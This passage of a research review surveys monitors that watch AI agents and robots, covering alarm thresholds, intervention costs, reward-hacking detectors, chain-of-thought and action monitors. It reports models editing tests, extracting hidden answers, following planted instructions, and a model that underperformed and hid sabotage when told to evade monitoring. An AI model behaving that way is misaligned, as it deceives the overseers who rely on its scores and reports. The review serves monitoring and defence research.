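Cao and colleagues simulated the random number described above and two oscillators, with 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. The first oscillator had a valid certificate until step 100, when the researchers began adding a disturbance. The second had a neural-network controller and a learned certificate that was invalid from the start.

| System | Measure | Impatient | Constant | Patient |
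|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number, valid certificate | Highest false-alarm rate from any starting state | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| First oscillator, valid certificate | Highest false-alarm rate from any starting state | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First oscillator with disturbance | Starting states with more alarms than the limit allows | 82.6% | 82.1% | 79.9% |
| Second oscillator, invalid certificate | Starting states with more alarms than the limit allows | 80.6% | 79.0% | 78.4% |

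The false-alarm rates stayed well within their limits. The figures of about 80% are the share of starting states from which at least slightly more than 5% of runs set off an alarm (13.6% for the impatient setting), so they are not detection rates. With the patient threshold, the monitor raised an alarm in only 47% of all runs with each invalid certificate. It was also slow. On the second oscillator, the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms when runs ended after 100 steps.

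A system can stay safe even when its certificate is invalid. The disturbed oscillator never left its safe region, so all its alarms were false as warnings of a violation, though they correctly identified an invalid certificate. The 5% limit covers only alarms on valid certificates. A system can also head for danger without triggering an alarm if B does not rise enough to count as evidence. Cao and colleagues state that the monitor tests the certificate and does not predict whether the system will leave the safe region.

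An alarm can still help prevent violations. The second oscillator left its safe region in 42.9% of runs, and stopping when the alarm went off reduced this to 22.7%. The alarm therefore came early enough to prevent fewer than half of the violations.

### Stopping a robot arm

The researchers also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack without leaving a box-shaped workspace. They trained a certificate for each task on 20 normal runs, then introduced six faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 90° or pushing the arm with a constant force. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

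Because missing an exit can have serious consequences, the main test used the impatient setting and a base limit of 10% instead of 5%, which together allow false alarms in up to about 27% of runs. The monitor raised no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The table shows the results for the 180 runs with a fault.

| | No stop | Impatient | Constant | Patient |
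|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an alarm | – | 137 | 131 | 63 |
| Runs that left the workspace | 83 | 19 | 40 | 65 |
| Tasks completed | 12 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Median warning before an exit, in steps | – | 52 | 64 | 50.5 |

At 20 steps per second, a warning of 52 steps is 2.6 seconds. The constant threshold has the longest median warning, even though none of its alarms came earlier than the impatient ones. The median covers only exits that had a warning, so it can rise when the monitor misses the fastest exits. Under some faults, the arm left the workspace in 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated.

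With the impatient setting, 137 stops kept the arm from leaving the workspace 64 times. When the fault was a push of 10 newtons, the arm never left the workspace, but the monitor stopped it in 15 of 30 runs. These unnecessary stops reduced the number of completed tasks by only two, mainly because most faulty runs would have failed anyway. Finishing the tasks required correcting the movement commands with data from a few further runs, after which the arm completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace once.

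### Replaying a run from the moment of the alarm

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues designed RESCUE to test whether acting on an alarm leads to a better outcome than letting the run continue. RESCUE concerns task failure, not violations of safety constraints. Every failure in its tests happened because a simulated robot ran out of time after 220 steps.

The method saves the complete state of the robot and its control model every 8 or 10 steps, then restores each saved state and replays the rest of the run several times with different responses. One response is to continue as before. Another is a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, may lower itself and release its grip, and pulls back before the control model takes over again. Small random changes to the arm's movements make the replays differ, so the share that succeed under each response estimates its chance of success. The design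 is counterfactual because it shows what would have happened if the robot had acted differently from the same state.

The researchers ran π0.5 and a second vision-language-action model, OpenVLA-OFT, on 1,562 tasks. They recorded 262 failed runs and simulated 128,340 replays. One of their two main measures, the recoverability horizon, is the last saved state from which an available response has at least a 50% estimated chance of success. The other is the expected cost per completed task compared with never intervening. Cost is measured in resets, and a typical successful run counts as 0.1 resets.

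### Detecting a failure, detecting it in time and preventing it

OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on one set of tasks with altered conditions. Continuing was likely to succeed from at least one saved state in only 14 of these runs, and the scripted recovery was likely to succeed from at least one in 33. In 32 runs, neither response was likely to work from any saved state, so even a perfectly timed alarm would probably not have prevented those failures.

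The script was not always better than continuing. For π0.5, the script and continuing were each likely to succeed from at least one state in 25 of 55 failed runs. When the researchers deliberately weakened OpenVLA-OFT, the script reduced the number of recoverable runs from 50 to 43 in one group and from 51 to 41 in another.

Many alarms also came too late. The steps-since-progress monitor, which counts how long the arm has barely moved, detected 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but its alarm came at step 133 on average. Where a horizon existed, the median horizon was step 44 for continuing and step 64 for the scripted recovery. Alarms were late partly because the horizon passes so early. Even alarms at random times came after it in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures.

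### The cost of a false alarm

Stopping a doomed run early and starting again can still save time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the highest false-alarm rate at which this is worthwhile:

f* = b / (1 − b) · d · s / w.

Here b is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor detects, s is the saving from stopping a failed run early, and w is the loss from interrupting a successful one.

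For OpenVLA-OFT with the steps-since-progress monitor, b was 13.7% and d was 88%. Each detected failure saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets. Each false alarm added the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to restart a task it would have finished. The highest worthwhile false-alarm rate was therefore 1.0%. The researchers had set the threshold for a 5% rate, and the rate in the test was 7.25%. Acting on the alarms raised the combined robot time and resets per completed task by the equivalent of 0.084 resets, or about 28%. The alarms still raised this total when the researchers gave the robot's time five times as much weight relative to a reset.

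The precision rule from the first section gives the same result. With these costs, more than 93% of alarms would have to be correct, but only about 66% were.

Having alarms trigger the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, no monitor clearly beat never intervening in the main tests of the two models. The researchers then chose each threshold to minimise cost on one set of runs and tested it on held-out runs. For five of the eight pairs of monitor and intervention, the chosen thresholds gave no alarms on the held-out runs. Only one pair had a lower estimated cost than never intervening, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

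Stopping was sometimes worthwhile when failures were more common. In tests with the weakened OpenVLA-OFT, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity reduced resets per completed task in three of six evaluations. The largest reduction, 0.043, came in the evaluation where 34% of runs failed.

### Choosing a fair comparison

None of the 15 combinations of monitor and test set reduced costs compared with never intervening. Yet when the researchers applied five standard measures of detection and timing to each combination, the monitors passed 61 of the 75 tests.

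Five of them did beat random alarms raised at the same rate, but this was a weak test, because even a version of the steps-since-progress monitor with its score deliberately reversed beat random alarms on all four test sets. Timing may explain part of this, since a false alarm early in a run wastes less work than a late one. It is therefore more useful to compare the monitors with never intervening.

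The detection scores were also high because all failed runs lasted 220 steps, so counting steps was enough to separate them perfectly from successful ones. When the researchers compared only the early parts of runs, the steps-since-progress monitor's score fell from 0.98 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. For OpenVLA-OFT, stopping every unfinished run at step 168 added only 0.004 resets, far less than acting on this monitor's alarms.

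### Alarms for software agents

Accurate alarms can also make software agents worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict whether an agent would fail. Given one failed and one successful run, the model ranked the failed one as riskier about 94% of the time. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, these interventions reduced the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%.

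Vasudev and colleagues explain that an intervention can rescue a failing run or disrupt a successful one. If r is the share of failing runs rescued and q is the share of successful runs disrupted, intervening helps on balance only when the failure rate is above q/(r + q). In a pilot test on simulated household tasks, r was 12% and q was 56%, so the failure rate had to exceed 82%. The actual failure rate was 89%, and in the full test the best intervention raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

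A monitor can do better if its training data include the results of intervening. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed similar household tasks from the same point with different responses. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, the best choice was to hand over to an expert in 46% of cases and to give up in 48%. A threshold on the risk of failure cannot separate these cases, even if the predicted probabilities are accurate. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a controller on the outcomes of each response. On 300 new tasks, it handed over to GPT-5.4 in 35% of cases, and 45% of tasks succeeded. A controller based on the risk of failure handed over in 48% of cases, and 37% of tasks succeeded.

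If the response to an alarm is to try again, the comparison also has to account for the possibility that a second attempt would succeed by luck, without the monitor. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), which studies coding agents, recommends comparing responses with the same number of attempts.

### From task failure to safety constraints

Under RESCUE's formula, a monitor can raise more false alarms and still be worth using when a miss does more harm. Suppose one run in 1,000 would break a safety constraint, each violation does as much harm as 100 resets, and the monitor's alarms prevent 88% of violations. If a false alarm still does as much harm as 1.24 resets, acting on alarms is worthwhile up to a false-alarm rate of about 7%, compared with 1% for the robot's timeouts. If half of the alarms that would have prevented violations came too late, the limit would fall to about 3.5%.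 The finding that raising no alarms often did the least harm overall therefore does not carry over to serious violations, but a monitor is still less useful when its alarms are late or violations are rare.

Preventing a violation can also be easier than saving a failing task. A robot about to leave its workspace may only need to stop, while one about to run out of time has to finish the task. In Cao and colleagues' main test, stopping the arm prevented 77% of exits from the workspace but didn't help it complete more tasks. This works only where stopping is safe, which it isn't for the moving car in the section on shields.

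Counterfactual tests are harder to run for safety constraints. The tester has to restore the same state repeatedly, which is possible in a simulator or an isolated copy of a computer system but not after a real email has gone out. Testers also need many runs to observe rare violations. If one run in 1,000 contained a violation, RESCUE's 1,562 runs would have included only one or two. Researchers can stage more violations, but then they need other data to estimate the base rate.

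Some violations also happen too fast for evidence to accumulate. The PocketOS deletion took a single call, so a monitor that needs dozens of steps would have been too slow unless the agent's earlier steps had already looked suspicious. Preventing such a deletion requires a check on the call itself.

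## Unusually high scores as evidence of rule-breaking

A check on a single action can also use the score that the action earns as evidence. If a coding agent passes every test within a minute on a task that defeats most programmers, it may have written excellent code, or it may have edited the tests. Editing the tests is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that the designers did not intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an early case in which people rewarded an agent for grasping a ball with a claw. The agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned a high reward.

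Reward hacking breaks a safety constraint whenever the agent gets its reward by a method the rules forbid, such as changing the tests or reading a hidden answer file. In these cases, high reward is only a clue that the agent may have broken a rule, whereas in the exploding bandit, high reward caused the harm directly.

### How choosing the best score selects violations

Suppose that 1 candidate action in 100 breaks a rule and that such an action always scores higher than any action that follows the rule. An agent that picks at random breaks the rule 1% of the time, but an agent that picks the highest-scoring of 20 candidates breaks it whenever at least one of the 20 is a violation, which has probability 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

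| Candidates compared | Chance that the chosen action is a violation | Violations missed per 1,000 actions by a monitor that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 5 | 5% | 5 |
| 20 | 18% | 18 |
| 100 | 63% | 63 |
| 500 | 99% | 99 |

If a designer sets the threshold using random actions and accepts one missed violation per 1,000 actions, the monitor will therefore miss 18 per 1,000 once the agent starts choosing the highest-scoring of 20 actions. This happens because violations are more common among the chosen actions, even though the monitor still misses the same share of them. That share may also rise, because an action that fools the scoring system may fool the monitor in the same way. Training has a similar effect to choosing among many candidates, because it makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that scored well.

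An unusually high score can be misleading even if the score is a good guide to most actions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a mixture of true quality and an irrelevant feature that people happened to reward. It gives an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable outputs, although the reward had seemed to predict acceptability well.

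### Departure from a trusted agent

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) studied how reward hacking grows with an agent's abilities. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-glucose control and an arcade game. More capable agents earned less of the true reward with five of the flawed rewards, and the drop was sudden with four of those.

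In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller models merged their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models parked their cars on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised both the average speed and the average journey time.

Sudden changes like this give little warning, so the researchers set up a test for detectors. Each detector received a trusted agent, which people had checked and found acceptable though not outstanding. The detector then had to classify other agents as acceptable or problematic without seeing their true reward. The test had 74 agents, 38 of them problematic. One researcher had labelled the agents by their true reward and excluded ambiguous ones.

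The detectors did not use the measured reward either. At regular intervals, they measured the Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger distance between the probabilities that the two agents gave to each possible action. Each detector's score was the average or the range of these distances over the run. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random problematic agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one (50% for guessing).

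| Task and flaw in the reward | Problematic agents | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
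| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and no detector was best on all of them. The researchers also reported each detector's highest F1 score, using a threshold chosen after seeing the results. On the first task, all three scored 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten agents.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the same idea to prevent reward hacking, on the grounds that an agent that hacks its reward often does things a trusted agent almost never does. Human drivers, for example, hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely. The proposed training method penalises departures from the trusted agent's behaviour, and a theorem links the size of these departures to a lower bound on how much the true reward improves.

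A hack can also involve only a small departure from trusted behavior. Developers of language models commonly track the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a model can adopt a superficial trick, such as a flattering tone, while hardly changing this measure. Departures also occur without hacking, since an agent that legitimately outperforms a mediocre trusted agent must behave differently from it.

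### Disagreement between judges

An alarm could also go off when several reward models, or judges, give the same output very different scores, since a trick that fools one judge may not fool the others. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that this trigger misses any error that all the judges share.

Suppose there are J judges, each judge's errors have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

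v = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With five judges whose errors are uncorrelated, v is 0.2σ². If the correlation is 0.6, v is 0.68σ², so the five judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. As the correlation rises, v grows but disagreement among the judges shrinks. An output that every judge overrates by the same amount therefore gets a high average score without triggering an alarm.

Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the judges can't be detected from their scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer were really two points better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as the result of a program that checks the answer.

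They also calculate how much choosing the highest-scoring answer can inflate its score. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped and the judges have no constant bias, the highest average score among K answers overstates that answer's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average. For K = 20, this limit is about 1.1σ with independent judges and 2.0σ with a correlation of 0.6. Raising K to 1,000 increases both limits by about half.

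Five judges scored 32 answers that a very small language model gave to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The 32 answers included a correct one for about 37% of the problems, but the answer with the highest average score was correct for only 10%. Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a plain average.

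In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a model against the average score of four judges. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the average score kept rising. An alarm based on that score would have registered the decline as an improvement.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes using the reward model's internal activity to detect reward hacking, instead of comparing its scores with others. One model searches for answers that exploit the reward model, while an auditor learns to recognise them from that activity. The auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious answers during training.

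### Monitors that read the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second language model to read an agent's reasoning and flag exploits. According to the summary in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), this monitor did better than monitors that saw only outcomes, but strong training pressure taught agents to hide their intent.

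*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitors given only the final answers did much worse than those given the reasoning. It tested small models that pass information through the same layers several times before producing each word. In some examples, the link between the answer and a hint in the prompt was explicit in the reasoning but missing from the final answer.

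However, the benefit of seeing the reasoning depends on the monitor. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined records of reward hacking from eleven public collections. Removing the reasoning from the records lowered the AUROC of Qwen Flash from 0.977 to 0.950, but raised that of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849. A plausible explanation in the reasoning may distract a weak monitor more than it helps.

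Quan and colleagues' main test used 5,021 records and six inexpensive models without special training as monitors. All the monitors used the same suspicion threshold of 50 out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean records, Qwen 3.5 Flash 3.5%, and GPT-5 Nano 35.3%. GPT-5 Nano gave higher suspicion scores in general, so a threshold that suits one monitor can cause far too many false alarms with another.

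The monitors also did worse on the records most like an agent's work. On the two collections where models used tools over many turns, the four strongest monitors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other collections, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. The collections also differ in length, subject and labelling, so tool use may not be the only cause.

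Reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

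OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show how often Astra would try to in normal use. But according to Astra's system card, quoted in the forum post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI's standard evaluations also found less incriminating information in the reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design and that several safety experts worry less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people can no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

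### Measuring how early the reward becomes available

Wang and colleagues developed TRACE to detect cheating when a model's written reasoning shows no sign of it. It is the best tested of the detectors here that use reward itself as a signal. It relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. A model that copies a leaked answer has that answer from the start, however much reasoning it writes afterwards.

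TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points and forces the model to answer at each one. For mathematics, it samples five answers per point and records the share that earn the reward. It then plots this share against the amount of reasoning used and computes the area under the curve. In the invented example below, the area is the average of the five points.

| Reasoning kept | Honest solution: share rewarded | Copied answer: share rewarded |
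|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| TRACE score | 0.32 | 0.96 |

Both solutions earn the full reward, so the final score does not distinguish them. TRACE sets its threshold at the same model's average score before reinforcement learning, on the assumption that the model had not yet learned to hack. If that average were 0.4, only the copied answer would raise an alarm.

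The researchers built two kinds of loophole for mathematics and two for programming. In one mathematics test, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In the other, the scoring program accepted any negative number. In one programming test, the prompt contained a solution that the model was told not to use, and in the other, the scoring program accepted any code containing the word "else".

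Wang and colleagues labeled a response a hack if it earned the reward only because of the loophole. To test this, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one, or scored the response with the loophole closed, and checked whether the model still succeeded. This test gives stronger evidence than another model's opinion, but it requires knowing where the loophole is.

TRACE was compared with language models that read the complete reasoning. In one test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained with leaked answers and then given problems with and without leaks. On mathematics, TRACE had an F1 score of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a monitor based on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32B monitor scored less than 0.1. When only part of the mathematics training data had a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

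The negative-number loophole shows why reading a model's reasoning can fail to reveal hacking. The model solved the problem in the usual way and then put a minus sign in front of the answer, so almost nothing in the text looked wrong. When TRACE forced the model to answer early, its answers were already negative and earned the reward. Neither the length of the reasoning nor the Kullback-Leibler divergence revealed the hacking, and the divergence rose in much the same way for honest and hacking models.

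TRACE can also help designers find a loophole they do not know about. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model to compare them. The model correctly identified the problem number as the source of the leak. It did not identify the source when the groups were based on the reasoning monitor's labels.

These results come from small models with simple loopholes, and the monitors were older models that may be much weaker than 2026 models. F1 also depends on how common hacks are, so it does not show how many false alarms TRACE would raise in ordinary use. TRACE cannot work if the model skips its reasoning, as one small model did after finding the "else" loophole.

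Honest responses can also have high TRACE scores. A model may know the answer to an easy problem immediately but still write a long solution, which Wang and colleagues call overthinking. They suggest measuring overthinking on problems without loopholes and adjusting the threshold. If the original model already exploited some loopholes, the threshold would be too high and TRACE would miss hacks. Wang and colleagues also expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach a model to hide the shortcut until the end of its reasoning.

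Like the replays used to test robot monitors, TRACE needs many trials from the same point, which limits its use as an alarm for agents. It therefore suits tasks where the system can score an answer before using it, or where an accurate copy of the environment exists.

### What counts as a hack

A detector's measured error rates depend on which runs the testers label as hacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. A 50% time horizon is how long people would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

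METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the evaluated model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

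| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Leaving out the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, because the model had apparently cheated in every run of those tasks. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the model could not have succeeded honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

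The choice of how to label ambiguous runs also affects a monitor's precision. Suppose a monitor flags 100 runs, of which 60 are clear hacks, 20 are honest and 20 are ambiguous. Its precision is 60% if the ambiguous runs count as honest and 80% if they count as hacks.

Researchers differ on what counts as rule-breaking. *OWE-Bench* (2026) counts an exploit attempt only if the agent acts on it and the commands themselves reveal its purpose. It lists eleven borderline cases separately, including runs in which an agent took measurements with an edited copy of a checker. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates deliberate exploits from unearned passes, in which a weak test accepts inadequate work.

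Judges may also disagree about the same run. In one set of 420 runs from *BAITBENCH* (2026), a Claude judge and a GPT judge agreed on 86.4%. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most runs fell into one category. Cohen's κ, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.521. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) needs no judges because it plants known loopholes, such as a hidden solution file, and automatically records when an agent uses one. Its labels are exact but cover only the hacks the designers thought of.

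A drop in detected hacks is also hard to interpret. METR warned that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI's alignment tests suggest that Astra does behave better, but Astra's reasoning is also less revealing, so the drop in flags could partly reflect better concealment.

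### Honest excellence

The main objection to treating high scores as suspicious is that designers train agents to get them. An alarm on every exceptional result would penalize the best legitimate work, and the problem would grow as agents improved.

Suppose one action in 100 is a violation. Honest actions score 0 on average and violations score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The second column of the table shows how strongly a given score suggests a violation. The third shows the same measure after better training raises the honest average to 1 while violations stay the same.

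| Score | Chance of a violation, honest average 0 | Chance of a violation, honest average 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 36% | 4% |
| 4 | 80% | 11% |

A score of 4 is strong evidence that the first agent broke a rule, but only weak evidence that the second did. If a designer keeps the old threshold after the agent improves, most alarms will be false. The calculation also requires knowing how well honest actions score, which is hard to estimate when an agent does something no person or earlier system has done.

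Closer analysis of the same scores does not show whether they were earned by breaking rules. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compares two cases that produce identical training records. In one, every answer that the scoring program accepts is correct, while in the other, some accepted answers are hacks. A monitor that uses only the training record must raise alarms equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

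A stricter or independent check can separate the two cases. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) runs each submission through an ordinary set of tests and a stricter version that blocks three known tricks. It confirms a hack only if the code contains one of the tricks, passes the ordinary tests and fails the strict ones. It combines these conditions because a trick in the code may never run, the solution may be correct without it, and a submission may fail the strict tests for an unrelated reason.

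An independent check can also show when training stops producing real improvement. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models on medical questions using a weak or a strong grader, then tested them on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training with the strong grader, but with the weak grader it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A high reward early in the weak-grader run mostly reflected better answers, while later increases came with worse ones.

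The agent's behaviour before the final result can also help reveal rule-breaking. In *BAITBENCH*, agents ran machine-learning experiments in which a shortcut could raise the visible score. Agents that hacked were more likely to keep whichever experiment had the best visible score. The number of experiments an agent kept distinguished hacking runs from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.759. This signal is a useful reason to investigate an agent but weak grounds for blocking it, since honest researchers also keep results that score well.

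A transcript of the agent's actions may still not be enough to detect hacks. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model received the task, the transcript and the result, but no records from the computer that ran the test. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than random guessing. Results were much better in *RH-Detect*, probably because many of the hacks in that collection are visible in the text.

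*BenchShield* used several kinds of evidence to decide its labels. The transcript shows what the agent tried, the grader's source code shows which attempts could affect the score, and the record of the outcome shows whether an attempt did. The system's configuration shows whether the loophole existed at all. An overseer can keep these records out of the agent's reach and examine them when a score is unusually high. As with other escalations, this check only delays an honest agent.

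## Monitors on working software agents

A coding agent working on a user's project rarely gets a score that a monitor could flag as suspiciously high, so most monitors compare each action with what the user asked for. Researchers test these monitors on actions that people have labelled, and companies that run them on live agents have published some results.

### What counts as a violation

Ning and colleagues, who developed the DeAction monitor described in the first section, call an action misaligned if it fails any of three conditions. The action must serve the user's instruction and not one planted on the screen, have no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and plausibly help with the task, even indirectly. An inefficient or unsuccessful action can still meet all three. Of the 1,000 misaligned actions in their benchmark, MisActBench, 562 follow planted instructions, 210 cause harm through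 the agent's own errors, and 228 are irrelevant to the task.

Three annotators labelled each action independently, and the majority vote decided the final label. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.84, much higher than the 0.521 between the two model judges of reward hacking in the previous section. They disagreed mostly about how serious a harm was.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) presents a benchmark of 324 actions, each labeled allowed, unrelated or unsafe. An unsafe action causes or enables a significant side effect that the task does not require, such as changing the wrong file or exposing private data. Human annotators chose the labels, but the paper does not state how many people judged each action or how often they agreed.

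Annotators for *OSGuard* saw exactly what the monitor receives, while those for MisActBench could also look at the screen after the action. Some of the actions missed on MisActBench may therefore be ones that no monitor could have judged beforehand.

### Errors on single actions

The table gives the miss and false-alarm rates of several monitors, with irrelevant actions also counted as violations. The rates were calculated from the published precision, detection and F1 figures, and those for *OSGuard* are approximate because of rounding.

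| Monitor | Benchmark | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction with GPT-5.1 Thinking | MisActBench | 23% | 7% |
| DeAction with GPT-5.1 Instant | MisActBench | 14% | 25% |
| DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MisActBench | 26% | 8% |
| InferAct with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MisActBench | 4% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | *OSGuard* | 10% | 4% |
| DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *OSGuard* | 22% | 9% |

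InferAct, an older method, infers which task the agent seems to be doing and compares it with the user's instruction. It misses few unacceptable actions because it flags most actions, including four in five acceptable ones.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best monitor on *OSGuard*, chose the right label for 79.9% of the actions. It labelled only about 69% of the unsafe actions as unsafe, but it would also have blocked some of the rest because it labelled them unrelated.

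Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan report that DeAction's accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 58% on their benchmark, *OSGuard*, compared with 84% on MisActBench. Most of this drop seems to come from *OSGuard*'s extra label. On MisActBench a monitor only has to decide whether to flag an action, while on *OSGuard* it must also separate unsafe actions from unrelated ones. DeAction recognised only 21% of the unsafe actions as unsafe. Its error rates on the two benchmarks are similar when it only has to decide whether to let an action through.

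DeAction's detection rate also depends on the kind of violation. In a separate breakdown by Ning and colleagues, it caught 90% of the actions that followed planted instructions, 74% of the agent's own harmful errors and 68% of irrelevant actions. The 74% figure is the most relevant to the PocketOS deletion, which involved no attacker. But harmful errors are rare in ordinary runs, and the researchers planted most of the 210 in the benchmark.

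### From single actions to complete tasks

*OSGuard* also includes 45 complete tasks in which the user's instruction is harmless but something in the environment makes a shortcut unsafe. In one, the user asks the agent to upload code changes to a shared repository from a folder that also contains a file with a secret key. A program then checks whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept the key private.

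Without a monitor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished all 45 tasks but broke a constraint in 17. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview checking every action, it broke a constraint in 15. The monitor made one unsafe run safe and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it. A monitor can mistake a shortcut for progress, just as the agent can. When the researchers tested Gemini on 58 single actions taken from runs of these tasks, it had labeled them correctly only half the time.

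DeAction made a much larger difference against planted instructions. In live tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 60% to 6% for an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. On ordinary tasks without attacks, DeAction flagged about 16% of steps. It gave the agent its reasons for flagging a step and let the agent revise the action up to three times. The agents completed roughly as many tasks as before. The checks took about 7 of the 28 seconds each step took.

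### Checking before an action runs

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that also checks actions before they run, instead of asking the user to approve each one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run without this check. Edits to files inside the user's project also skip it, because the user can review them later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier based on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

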